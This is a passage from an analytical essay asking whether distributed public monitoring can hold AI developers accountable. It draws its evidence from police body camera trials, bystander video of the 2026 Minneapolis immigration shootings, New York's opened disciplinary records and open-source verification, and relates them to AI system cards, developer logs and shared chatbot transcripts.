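# Can distributed public monitoring hold AI developers and deployments accountable?

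## What is distributed public monitoring, and how is it supposed to work?

In distributed public monitoring, many outsiders observe an institution, record what they see, pool it and publish it, without special access to the institution's premises, files or staff. Residents have monitored police forces and road builders this way, and campaigners have monitored manufacturers. Since chatbots reached the general public, people have also monitored artificial intelligence (AI). Users post screenshots of harmful or bizarre answers, and volunteers keep public databases of AI failures. Some of this monitoring covers deployments, meaning AI systems in use in a hospital, in a bank or on a phone, and some covers the developers that train the systems.

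Distributed public monitoring appeals partly because it can catch harms that appear only after a model's release. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) point out in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that many harms from language models are of this kind, and they would like mandated and funded monitoring to run alongside the informal efforts of volunteers and civil society. Another reason for its appeal is distrust of companies and governments. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions argues that companies drop their own rules when convenient and that governments overreach, and calls for watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users as a counterweight to both.

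Restaurants illustrate the difference between distributed public monitoring, formal audits and accountability. Diners who photograph their plates and post reviews are doing distributed public monitoring. There are many of them, nobody appointed them, and they see the dining room but never the cold store. A hygiene inspector carries out a formal audit, which is a structured examination against stated criteria by an appointed party with agreed or legal access to non-public information. The inspector opens the cold store and checks its temperature against the limit in the food code. The owner is accountable because they must explain the kitchen's conduct to the local council, which can fine them or shut the kitchen if the conduct was wrong.

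That use of "accountability" follows Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and is much narrower than the everyday one. Bovens requires an actor who is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. Openness alone is not enough, because publishing a document on a website does not ensure that any forum will scrutinise it. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined career or an uncomfortable hour in front of television cameras, and they only need to be possible. Bovens also notes that many public audit offices can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to stop it. So even a formal audit needs an enforcer, meaning any body able to impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court, a prosecutor, a large customer or an employer.

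### Who makes the record

Body cameras, bystander video and online investigation differ in who controls the evidence, though people often speak of them as one development. The police own their officers' body cameras, set the rules for switching them on, store the footage and have a large say in who sees it. Because the institution is recording itself, body cameras fall outside distributed public monitoring, whatever their effect on behaviour and however many are in use.

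With citizen video, the bystander owns the phone and can publish within minutes, so the police cannot withhold the recording. Coverage is patchy, though, because bystanders film only what happens in front of them and often start only once something has plainly gone wrong. Open-source investigation doesn't need a witness who meant to document the event. Investigators reconstruct it from videos, satellite images, posts and official records that other people made public for their own reasons. A single clip may show very little, but investigators can use the skyline in the background to work out where it was filmed and the shadows to work out the time of day.

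AI has a counterpart to each. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, is self-recording. A chatbot transcript that a user shares is closer to citizen video. Piecing together a company's conduct from court filings and altered web pages is open-source work. The distinction matters most after something has gone wrong, because the developer has a reason to leave the incident out of its system card but can't delete screenshots that other people have saved.

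### From a sighting to a change in conduct

A recording does nothing by itself. Before it alters what an institution does, five things have to happen:

1. Someone observes the conduct and records it.
2. Someone verifies the record, establishing that it is genuine and shows what it seems to show.
3. The report reaches an enforcer.
4. The enforcer acts and imposes a cost.
5. The institution changes its conduct.

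A report can fail at any point. A clip may be real but come from another year or another town. A newspaper may run a true story that no regulator reads, or a regulator may read it and find that no law covers the case. Even if the institution is fined, it may pay and carry on as before.

The chain also works in advance. An institution that expects misconduct to end in a penalty may decide against it, and economists have a standard way of writing this down. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of discovery and conviction and the size of the punishment as things the public chooses, partly through what it spends on police and courts. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the arithmetic in its plainest form: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100. For public monitoring, that single chance breaks into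 four:

expected cost = P(observed) × P(verified) × P(reaches an enforcer) × P(enforcer acts) × size of the cost

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding. The fifth step is the institution's response. If the institution cares only about money, it stops the misconduct when the expected cost exceeds the gain.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company saves $20,000 each time it skips a safety check and would lose $1 million if an enforcer penalised it for doing so. Outsiders notice and report one skipped check in five. Half of those reports survive verification, 40 percent of the verified ones reach an enforcer, and the enforcer acts on one in twenty of those it receives.

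| Invented scenario | Observed | Enforcer acts | Overall chance of a penalty | Expected cost per skipped check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 5% | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| Observation doubles | 40% | 5% | 0.4% | $4,000 |
| Outsiders see everything | 100% | 5% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Enforcer acts more often | 20% | 60% | 2.4% | $24,000 |

Doubling any of the factors doubles the expected cost. Doubling observation raises it from $2,000 to $4,000, but the company gains $20,000 by skipping checks, so it goes on skipping them. Even perfect observation leaves skipping profitable. Only the last row changes the decision, and it does so with no more observers than at the start. Enforcement has more room to grow than observation here because it began so low. In a field where enforcers acted on nearly everything and outsiders saw nearly nothing, the advice would be to increase observation instead.

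Repeated offences make enforcement look more effective than it is. Stigler notes that the chance of at least one penalty over *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance for a single offence. At the starting point, a company that skips 500 checks has about a 63 percent chance of at least one penalty. There will probably be a scandal, a fine and a good deal of press, but the company will have saved $10 million against expected penalties of $1 million.

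The formula is crude, partly because the table holds the other chances fixed when observation rises, though in practice they change. If twice as many reports go to the same few people who can check them, the share they verify may halve, and the extra observation achieves nothing. The share can also rise, since ten recordings from different angles are easier to verify than one. The formula also treats doubling the chance of punishment as equivalent to doubling the fine, which research on crime contradicts. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin, the criminologist whose work it summarises, narrows this further in *Deterrence* to the certainty of apprehension.

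Apprehension is the job of the police and comes near the enforcement end of the chain. Filming an offender whom nobody arrests is not apprehension, so the research does not by itself show that widespread phone cameras would deter crime. The research also concerns people who commit crimes, and applying it to companies is an assumption.

Evidence from outside criminal justice supports the same conclusion as the table. In *Social Accountability*, Fox (2015) reviewed evaluations, mainly 25 quantitative studies, of schemes that give citizens information about public services or a part in overseeing them. Schemes that relied on information alone had mixed results. The more promising ones combined what Fox calls "voice", citizens speaking up, with "teeth", the state's capacity to respond. When citizens did get the state to respond, they often did so by prompting an official oversight body to act,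 which is the third and fourth steps of the chain.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Enforcers have some choice in how they learn of misconduct. The best-known account of that choice is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which examines how the US Congress oversees the agencies that carry out its laws. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems whether or not anyone has complained, by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens and interest groups to complain, and then respond. A formal audit is similar to police patrol oversight, while distributed public monitoring is closer to the fire alarm kind.

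McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want to be re-elected, and thought they would therefore prefer alarms to patrols. McCubbins restates the reasoning in *Abdication or Delegation?*. Waiting for complaints saves the time legislators would spend searching for problems. A complaint also shows that some voter cares about the problem, whereas a patrol may find problems that no constituent cares about. And a legislator who answers a complaint can claim credit for the repair. On this view, critics who saw few patrols and concluded that Congress had abandoned oversight were looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

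Patrols cost money. Stigler cites the Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 spent $1,272,000 plus overhead to inspect 12,625 plants for honest labelling of furs and textiles and settle 213 cases. That comes to about $100 a plant, or $6,000 a case. Stigler complained that the agency had no criterion for judging whether this was too much enforcement or too little.

Although alarms are convenient for legislators, they may miss the worst conduct. McCubbins claims that alarms secure better compliance because they bring targeted sanctions and rewards, but that depends on outsiders noticing the problem. Constituents can't raise an alarm about a harm they can't perceive, and much of what an AI developer does takes place on its own computers.

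The 1984 alarm also depended on legal powers and procedures. Magazinnik's lecture slides on the article, in *The Bureaucracy*, list what Congress can provide: access to information, standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help for groups that want to organise. McCubbins adds the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to announce their plans, take comments and respond to the evidence. The alarm also reached Congress, which had power over the agency's budget. A person who posts a chatbot transcript has at best some of this support, and the post may not reach anyone with the power to act on it.

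*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews the problems with relying on people who raise the alarm, whom it calls sentinels. Sentinels can be biased. Someone whom an agency wrongly refuses a benefit will complain, but someone who wrongly receives one will keep quiet, so an official who listens only to complaints hears about the wrongful refusals and misses the wrongful awards. Sentinels with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that the enforcer stops listening. In their own model of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's warnings about an incumbent can inform voters well, provided voters can check them with almost no effort or expense. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the evidence as fake. This finding again concerns the second step of the chain, and it suggests that making reports easier to verify may help more than gathering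 more of them.

Patrols also have the advantage that an inspector who draws cases at random can estimate how common a fault is. A thousand complaints about a product could mean that it is dangerous or just that it is popular, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many people used it without trouble.

### Conduct or publicity

Evidence about any kind of monitoring has to show whether the institution changed its conduct or only received publicity. Counts of videos, reports, articles and views measure the early steps of the chain. Political scientists have studied congressional oversight in a similar way. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) reports that almost all empirical work recorded when and how oversight took place but did not examine whether it worked.

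Answering this properly takes a measurable problem that both parties want to reduce. For their own study, Ban and Hill chose improper payments, which are payments that a federal agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Agencies estimate the rate by auditing a sample of the previous year's payments. Ban and Hill matched those rates to congressional hearings and found that an agency's rate fell in the years after its officials testified. The fall was small, roughly a tenth of the one percent annual reduction that the White House budget office has cited as a success. Across all audited programmes, the average rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, after two decades of hearings and five statutes. Committees do not choose witnesses at random, so it is not certain that the hearings caused the fall, although agencies' rates showed no earlier trend that would explain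 it.

The measured rate of improper payments went up in the year of a hearing. Ban and Hill think officials had started to look harder and found errors that were there all along. A rising count of AI incidents can likewise accompany better conduct, or at least better knowledge of it.

Monitoring can also change conduct in unwanted ways. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, the economist Canice Prendergast argues that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. According to the paper, Los Angeles police officers under closer oversight cut back on fighting crime to stay out of trouble. Officers who make fewer stops give people fewer occasions to complain, so a study that counted only complaints would record an improvement.

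## Did body cameras change how police behave?

Body cameras have been tested more rigorously than any other reform aimed at police violence, because a force can randomly choose which officers wear them. With body cameras, police record themselves, whereas in distributed public monitoring the public does the recording. Both assume that people behave better when they know someone is recording them, and the trials test that assumption.

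A camera is supposed to make officers more conscious of how their conduct looks and make misconduct more likely to be discovered. A member of the public who notices the camera may also calm down, which gives the officer less reason to use force. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) point out in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* that this works only if people stay aware of the camera. Officers may forget they are wearing one, and in three earlier studies most members of the public could not remember whether the officer had worn one.

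### The trials

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first randomised trial, which ran for a year in Rialto, California. The researchers randomly chose on which of 988 shifts the 54 officers would wear cameras. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. Complaints against the department fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it.

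Before the full study came out, Rialto's police released its main figures, a 60 percent fall in the use of force and an 88 percent fall in complaints. According to Motherboard's *Researchers Release Full Data from 2012 Police Body Cam Study*, this was basically the one study that supporters of cameras kept citing.

Both percentages compare the department with its own past, so they do not come from the random assignment of shifts. Two of the three complaints arose on shifts with cameras. The gap between 8 and 17 uses of force does come from the random assignment, but it is uncertain. One test put the rate of force without cameras at between 0.91 and 4.78 times the rate with them, a range that includes no difference. A second test, using rates per 1,000 contacts with the public, found a statistically significant difference.

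Officers also used less force on the shifts without cameras. Ariel and colleagues think officers had learned restraint on the camera shifts and carried it over to the others, which is plausible because the same people worked both. But anything else that changed in Rialto that year could have produced the same pattern. The officers wrote the force reports themselves, and Farrar, one of the three researchers, was the police chief.

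A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no detectable effect. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock report in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* that the city randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left 1,035 without. They published their analysis plan before they had any results, then followed the officers for at least seven months. Their best estimate was that cameras added 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could easily be zero or a reduction. Complaints rose by 57 per 1,000 officers, which could also easily be due to chance.

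Yokum and colleagues checked several reasons they might have missed a real effect. About a third of calls brought together officers with and without cameras, so the cameras might have restrained both groups, but neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have been restraining officers, so the researchers looked at use of force at night, when fewer of these are around, and again found no effect. Officers also used the cameras they were given, uploading about 665 videos a year each, and on 98 percent of days in 2016 the department averaged at least one video per call.

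*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) pooled ten trials in Britain and the United States, covering 2,122 officers in eight police forces and 4,915 shifts. The average effect on police use of force was close to zero (0.021 standard deviations), but results differed greatly between sites, with use of force rising at most sites and falling at others. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime programmes on their evidence, rates the body-camera programme in these trials "Ineffective".

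The same trials recorded 14 percent more assaults on officers when they wore cameras. Ariel and colleagues have suggested that self-conscious officers hesitate to take control of a situation. Officers reported the assaults themselves, and may have been more willing to report one when they had it on film. Lum and colleagues found a 15.9 percent increase across the wider research, but it was not statistically significant.

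### What the reviews add

Three reviews have pooled the results. Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies. *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (Williams, Weil and colleagues, 2021) added two newer ones, a large trial in New York City and a comparison of more than two thousand police departments. *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), written for the American Institutes for Research, covered American police reforms of every kind. Only 10 of its 18 studies concerned cameras, so it is weaker evidence about them than its title might suggest.

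| Review | Evidence pooled | Change in use of force | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | 30 camera studies | −6.8% (95% interval −19.5 to +7.9) | −16.6% (−30.0 to −0.7) |
| Williams and colleagues | The same data plus two newer studies | −9.6% (p = 0.152) | −16.9% |
| Jefferys and colleagues | 18 studies of all reforms, 10 on cameras | −11% (−25 to +5) | −18% (−39 to +12) |

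All three estimate a small drop in the use of force, but none can rule out that it stayed the same. The camera reviews have stronger evidence that complaints fell, but that fall is harder to interpret. Officers may be treating people better, or people may be less willing to complain when they know there is a video. *Monitoring Police with Body-Worn Cameras* (Ferrazares, 2023) linked Chicago's cameras to 29 percent fewer complaints about force, which could also have either explanation.

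Williams and colleagues view cameras more favourably than Lum and colleagues do. They argue that spillover between officers makes trials understate the benefits, and that even the big-city trials are too small to measure changes in use of force well, although Yokum and colleagues consider their own trial large enough to detect small effects. Williams and colleagues therefore use the best available estimates, whether or not they are statistically significant, and calculate that cameras return $4.95 in benefits for each dollar of cost. That is a reasonable way for a city to decide whether to buy cameras, but it doesn't establish that cameras change police conduct, because most of the estimated benefit comes from reduced force and the true reduction could be zero.

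The trials also measured force too broadly to isolate misconduct. Rialto counted reasonable and excessive force together, and the ten-trial study included any physical restraint during an arrest. If one use of force in ten were excessive, and cameras halved only those cases, total force would fall by 5 percent, too little for even the pooled studies to distinguish from zero. The trials are therefore good evidence against the large reductions once claimed for Rialto, but much weaker evidence that cameras have no effect on misconduct.

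Results also differ from place to place. *Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2018 field experiment in Brazil in which police used force 61.2 percent less often on dispatches with cameras and filed fewer incomplete reports. Nobody has yet shown which local conditions explain why results differ so widely.

### Officers decide when to record

One possible explanation is how much control officers have over recording. In the ten-trial study, officers were supposed to keep their cameras on for the whole shift, except in sensitive cases such as serious sexual assaults, but many did not. A follow-up analysis summarised by CrimeSolutions found that where officers followed the rule, use of force was 37 percent lower than in the comparison group, while where they chose when to record, it was 71 percent higher.

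Compliance was not randomly assigned, though. Forces whose officers follow a camera rule may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Lum and colleagues found the same tendency across their 30 studies and treat it as a hypothesis worth testing.

The rule on when to record affects how much officers record, whatever its effect on force. In an early pilot in Phoenix, Arizona, officers switched their cameras on in only 20 to 29 percent of encounters, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Phoenix, Arizona, Smart Policing Initiative*. *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation* (Hahne, 2022) describes a later study of more than 146,000 incidents in the city. When officers were required to start recording after they arrived, they did so about 40 percent of the time. When they were required to start on the way, the figure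 rose to about 73 percent, and one of the researchers put it at about 90 percent by 2022.

Officers' discretion over when to record can't be the whole explanation, since Washington's officers recorded nearly everything and their use of force still did not fall. Hardly anyone watches the footage, which may matter just as much. Phoenix supervisors check one randomly chosen video per officer per week, according to CrimeSolutions. Washington's officers each uploaded nearly 13 a week, so supervisors checking at the Phoenix rate would miss more than nine in ten. An officer who knows this has little reason to worry about being recorded unless somebody complains.

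### Footage as evidence

Once somebody complains, footage can make a considerable difference. Chicago gave cameras to its patrol officers district by district between June 2016 and December 2017. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) used this gradual rollout and 2,117 complaints to compare districts that had cameras with districts still waiting for them. Investigators mark a complaint "sustained" when the evidence shows the officer acted improperly, and "not sustained" when there is too little evidence to decide.

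Without cameras, investigators sustained 15.4 percent of these complaints, and cameras raised that by 9.9 percentage points. A sustained complaint can lead to discipline, which ranges from a note on the officer's record to firing. With cameras, investigators also dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence. That drop was not statistically significant on average over the whole period, but it was in most quarters after the first.

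After police began wearing cameras, the share of complaints that investigators ruled "not sustained" fell most for Black residents, from 53 to 18 percent. For white residents, it fell from 38 to 16 percent. White residents' complaints were still more likely to be sustained, at 45 percent compared with 31 percent for Black residents.

Çubukçu and colleagues knew whether a district had cameras, but generally not whether a camera had captured the incident. Every district had cameras by the end of 2017, which left none without them for comparison. Complainants had to sign a sworn statement in person, and the study left out the cases of the about 32 percent who never did. It also left out other complaints that ended without a finding and those that went to the police department's own internal affairs bureau. Its starting figure is therefore not comparable with the one in American University's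 *SPA Scholars Reveal Merits of Body-worn Cameras to Hold Police Accountable*, which reports that only 2 percent of Chicago complaints between 2011 and 2016 led to a sanction.

Footage can therefore settle disputes without deterring force. It mainly strengthens verification, and the other steps between a sighting and a change in conduct can stay as weak as they were. Suppose that one improper use of force in twenty leads to a complaint that investigators decide. Raising the share they sustain from 15.4 to 25.3 percent would raise the officer's chance of discipline from about 0.8 percent to 1.3 percent. That helps the people who complain, but an officer is unlikely to think about it during a struggle. Officers may also get used to the camera. Çubukçu and colleagues mention research on families filmed at home, in which parents soon ignored the camera and returned to their usual behaviour, including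 harsh behaviour.

This still counts as accountability in Bovens's sense, but it depended on independent investigators having direct access to the footage, an arrangement many cities lack. Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability is independent of the police department and can open footage in the system where the police store it. In New York, the police withheld video from the civilian review board in at least a couple of cases, although the law required them to cooperate. Çubukçu and colleagues cite reporting that the board upheld complaints twice as often when its investigators had footage.

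### Who controls the footage

The public usually has much less access than Chicago's investigators do. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) reports that departments routinely refuse to release footage even when officers kill someone.

The Phoenix police department releases footage in videos that it edits and narrates itself. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism at Arizona State University analysed 95 of these videos and obtained the uncut recordings for nine cases (*Phoenix police show violent encounters between officers and civilians in edited videos*, Cronkite News, 2025). In six of the nine, the department had cut footage of officers failing to give medical aid for two to ten minutes after shooting someone. About one in eight of the 95 videos left out officers' use of weapons such as beanbag rounds, and in four out of ten the department's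 narration covered or muted the original sound.

One of the videos was about Turrell Clay, an unarmed man who climbed onto a roof in January 2025 and died later that day. The department left out footage of him with his arms raised before officers fired projectiles at him. When the Howard Center asked for a longer recording, the department said it would take two to three years. After the *Arizona Republic* published extended footage, the center asked again and received the recording three days later.

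Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants, has a written policy that gives it discretion over releasing body camera video. The policy promises prompt release of video of deaths and serious injuries only when release is in the agency's "best interests", the Associated Press reported in *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency's 'best interests'* (2026). The director can delay release indefinitely, and the agency will hide officers' faces, names and badge numbers in any video it publishes. Its sister agency, Customs and Border Protection, filmed the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026 and had not released the footage by August.

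Local rules can be stricter. Chicago's police watchdog routinely publishes video of shootings within 60 days, whereas Philadelphia's police very rarely publish any and have no policy on when to do so. In Madison, Wisconsin, where the police promised to buy cameras after a fatal shooting, the proposed rules include releasing video within 15 days, according to Police1's *Wis. city officials iron out bodycam implementation after fatal OIS* (2026). Persistent outsiders can also get footage released. In Colorado, a press-freedom lawyer helped a requester obtain video of an officer holding a gun to an unarmed man's head, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Police bodycam footage in Colorado exposes ‘egregious’ misconduct* (2026).

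This control makes body cameras a weak example of monitoring from below. Outsiders have usually needed an independent agency, a records law or a lawyer to see the full recording.

### Logs that an institution keeps about itself

An AI developer's logs of what its systems did have the same weakness. The developer decides what to log, stores the logs on its own computers and chooses what to publish. A system card is more like a Phoenix police video than the raw footage, because the developer selects its contents and a reader can't tell from the card alone what is missing.

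The evidence from policing gives little reason to expect that keeping logs will by itself make a developer more careful. Logs are more likely to help an investigation after something has gone wrong, provided they exist and an investigator can read them. They are more likely to exist if logging is automatic than if the people being monitored choose what to record. For access, the arrangement to copy is Chicago's, where an outside body can open the records itself without asking the police to pick out the relevant parts. Nobody has tested the effect of that access separately from the effect of the cameras, but Chicago had both when the share of complaints sustained rose.

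Published extracts also need checking against the full record, and a deadline for release would stop an institution from waiting until public interest fades. Without either safeguard, outsiders depend on their own records. A bystander had filmed Clay with his arms up, so the department's version was not the only one. Users' saved transcripts can similarly help check a chatbot, but not the systems a developer runs internally.

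## Have citizen video and open-source investigation brought consequences?

In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot three people in Minneapolis in less than three weeks. They killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti, both US citizens, and wounded Julio Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan immigrant. Video contradicted the official account of each shooting. By mid-November, prosecutors had charged an agent in only one of the three cases, and the key recording in that case came from a city traffic camera, not a bystander.

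### What the videos showed in Minneapolis

Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, called Good's conduct an "act of domestic terrorism" and said Good had rammed officers with her vehicle. GBH (2026), a Boston public broadcaster, compared official statements with the footage. Videos from several angles show Good telling an officer "I'm not mad at you" shortly before Jonathan Ross, an ICE agent, opened fire. Ross fired while standing in front of her SUV, then twice more while moving to the driver's side as it pulled forward. The videos do not show clearly whether the SUV touched him.

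The videos are clearer about Pretti. Officials said he had approached Border Patrol officers with a handgun and violently resisted when they tried to disarm him, and one senior official said Pretti intended to "massacre law enforcement". Investigators collected half a dozen bystander videos, and Pretti doesn't brandish the gun, which he had a permit to carry, in any of them. He was holding his phone when an officer opened fire. At a Senate hearing in February, the Republican senator Rand Paul made the officials in charge of deportations watch a video of the shooting and questioned them about it. That meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because a forum demanded an explanation.

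In Sosa-Celis's case, Noem said that he and others had "ambushed" an officer, who fired a "defensive shot". Federal prosecutors charged Sosa-Celis and his roommate, Alfredo Aljorna, with assault. The traffic camera was about 50 yards away and recorded no sound. According to the Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news outlet, the footage shows Sosa-Celis throwing a snow shovel into the yard as Aljorna runs towards the house with an agent behind him. Aljorna slips, and the three men struggle for about 15 seconds. Nobody appears to swing anything at the agent, who gets up and takes a firing position once the other two are out of view.

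The authorities had this footage within hours. Minneapolis police gave it to state investigators, who passed it on to federal ones, but prosecutors filed charges without watching it, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting*. They first watched it more than three weeks later, then dropped the charges permanently. ICE's acting director said two agents appeared to have lied under oath. The city did not publish the video until April, about two months later, so its publication can't explain why prosecutors dropped the charges.

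| Person shot | Main recording | What happened to the official account | Charges against an agent by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renee Good | Bystander videos | Contradicted in part; contact with the SUV unclear | None |
| Julio Sosa-Celis | City traffic camera | Prosecutors dropped the case against him | State and federal |
| Alex Pretti | Bystander videos | Contradicted on the gun | None |

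GBH also covers two earlier shootings in the Chicago area. In one, Homeland Security said a driver had left an agent with "serious injuries", but local police officers' body cameras recorded the agent calling the injuries "nothing major". Police control of footage matters less when the officer under suspicion works for a different agency from the one that owns the cameras.

### Why the record changed faster than anything else

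Bystanders had supplied plenty of evidence in the two killings. The day Pretti died, the county prosecutor, Mary Moriarty, opened a website where anyone could submit possible evidence. In March, her office replaced it with a permanent site for evidence of any potentially unlawful conduct by federal agents. The office was already investigating 17 incidents that residents had reported, according to its *HCAO launches new evidence portal, establishes Transparency and Accountability Project* (2026).

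Moriarty still lacked the evidence the federal government held. On the day of Good's death, the FBI agreed to a joint investigation with the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, but federal officials called it off within hours, according to a timeline the Hennepin County Attorney's Office published in *Hennepin County Attorney’s Office, State of Minnesota, Bureau of Criminal Apprehension sue* (2026). After Pretti's death, federal agents kept the bureau away from the scene even though a judge had signed a search warrant, according to the office's *Evidence Submission Portal* (2026).

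The county and state sued for the evidence in March. In July they obtained Good's car and hard drives of withheld material, according to the office's *Hennepin County Attorney’s Office announces two-way evidence sharing* (2026). The local radio station KAXE (2026) reported that the material included body camera footage and officers' statements, and Moriarty said it would allow her office to fully evaluate whether to bring charges. A phone video can show where an officer stood and when he fired, but a self-defence claim also depends on what he believed and whether that belief was reasonable. His statement and the physical evidence may help to settle those questions.

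On October 1, the investigations were still "far from over" (Blume, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*, 2026). Good's family sued the government and several immigration officials the same day (AP, *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing*, 2026). On October 27, Pretti's parents were still pressing federal authorities for evidence (Keller and Thompson, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*, 2026). The Hennepin County Attorney's Office announcements up to November 16 include no charging decision in either killing.

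In May, Moriarty charged Christian Castro, the agent in Sosa-Celis's case, with four counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime. The bullet went through the front door of a house, through Sosa-Celis's leg and into the wall of a child's room, according to her office's *Hennepin County Attorney’s Office charges ICE agent in shooting of Julio Sosa-Celis* (2026). ICE called the charges "unlawful and nothing more than a political stunt", as 560 The Answer's *Minnesota county charges an ICE officer in a nonfatal shooting* reports. Castro spent three months in a Texas jail while the state's governor delayed his extradition. Texas released him in August, and Minnesota investigators arrested him in Minneapolis in September, according to NPR's *ICE agent appears in Minnesota court to face charges* (2026).

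Federal prosecutors have also charged Castro, but only with lying to investigators. *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting* (Gonzalez and Richer, 2026) describes this as the Justice Department's first prosecution of a federal officer for actions during the crackdown. One prosecutor on the case wrote that he had the "strongest objections" to leaving out more serious charges. The department has since fired him and is investigating how he handled the case. However, an anonymous source told Gonzalez and Richer that a civil rights inquiry into the shooting continues.

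Lying may be easier to prove from video than an unlawful shooting. The footage only has to contradict a particular statement, such as Castro's claim that a man hit him with a broom. Prosecutors trying to convict an officer over the shot itself also have to overcome any claim that it was justified. If lying is easier to prove, video is most dangerous to officials who give a detailed account early, and others may learn to say less.

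Even the record was only partly corrected. In May, three months after prosecutors abandoned the case, the Homeland Security press release accusing Sosa-Celis was still on the department's website.

Evidence of changed practice is weaker still. ICE suspended Castro in February, the same month that the end of Operation Metro Surge was announced. The operation had sent thousands of agents to the Minneapolis area. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, credited the state's residents with ending it in his office's *‘The people of Minnesota ended the surge’* (2026). Video of the killings may well have helped by fuelling the protests, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the deaths themselves or of the wider opposition to the operation. The end of one operation also doesn't show how agents will use force in the next, and ICE still has discretion over releasing body camera footage.

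### Opening the disciplinary files in New York

In 2020, New York State repealed section 50-a of its Civil Rights Law, which had kept police disciplinary records secret. The repeal exposed a great many incidents at once, whereas a video exposes only one. *This Is What Transparency Looks Like* (Nahra, Columbia Law Review, November 2025) did not find that misconduct by New York City's police fell afterward, but it did find that journalists covered police misconduct more.

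Nahra used an interrupted time series, a method for judging a reform that takes effect everywhere on one date. The researcher measures misconduct at regular intervals before the reform, fits a trend and extends it past the date of the reform. The extended line estimates what would have happened anyway. In its usual form, the model is

misconduct at time *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D* + error

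where *T* is the date of the reform and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The number *b* is the old trend, *c* is any sudden jump at the reform and *d* is any change in the trend. If publicity deterred officers, *c* or *d* should be negative.

The method assumes that nothing else changed the trend at the same time, which is hard to believe of New York in 2020, because the repeal came during the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests. Complaints from those protests alone contained more than 2,000 allegations against 460 identified officers. A surge like that can distort the comparison in either direction, depending on whether the incidents happened before or after the repeal.

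It is also unclear when any change in officers' behaviour would have begun. A police union sued to stop the repeal, and a federal appeals court did not reject the challenge until February 2021. Officers might have responded when the law passed, when the records appeared online, or when a reporter first called.

Another weakness of misconduct records is that most exist because somebody complained. Suppose officers commit 1,000 improper acts a month and the public reports 20 percent of them, giving 200 complaints. If the repeal cut misconduct by a tenth but publicity raised the share reported to 23 percent, complaints would rise to 207 even though misconduct had fallen. Comparing New York with similar cities where such records stayed closed would help account for the shocks of 2020, but not for this change in reporting.

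The study is therefore reasonable evidence that opening the files did not transform police conduct, and weaker evidence that it had no effect. Nahra describes an incident that suggests why the effect might be small. At a Brooklyn protest in May 2020, officers shoved protesters and insulted a man on the ground. The city's Civilian Complaint Review Board upheld most of the allegations and recommended penalties. Although the public can now read about the case, the police department still decides the punishment and can ignore the board's recommendations. Only one officer received a formal penalty, the loss of ten vacation days.

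The repeal also has not made disciplinary records fully public. Nahra cites ProPublica's finding that at least 88 percent of the disciplinary cases once in the department's public data had disappeared at some point, though some later reappeared.

### How investigators turn a clip into evidence

In Minneapolis, investigators knew where and when each shooting took place. A video from a war zone may arrive with no date, location or witness willing to come forward, so open-source investigators have to work out when and where it was filmed.

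Investigators start by preserving the material, because platforms remove violent videos and people delete posts that incriminate them. They save the file, the page around it, the web address and the time of capture, then compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so anyone can later check that a copy matches the file first saved. A matching hash doesn't prove that the original file was genuine.

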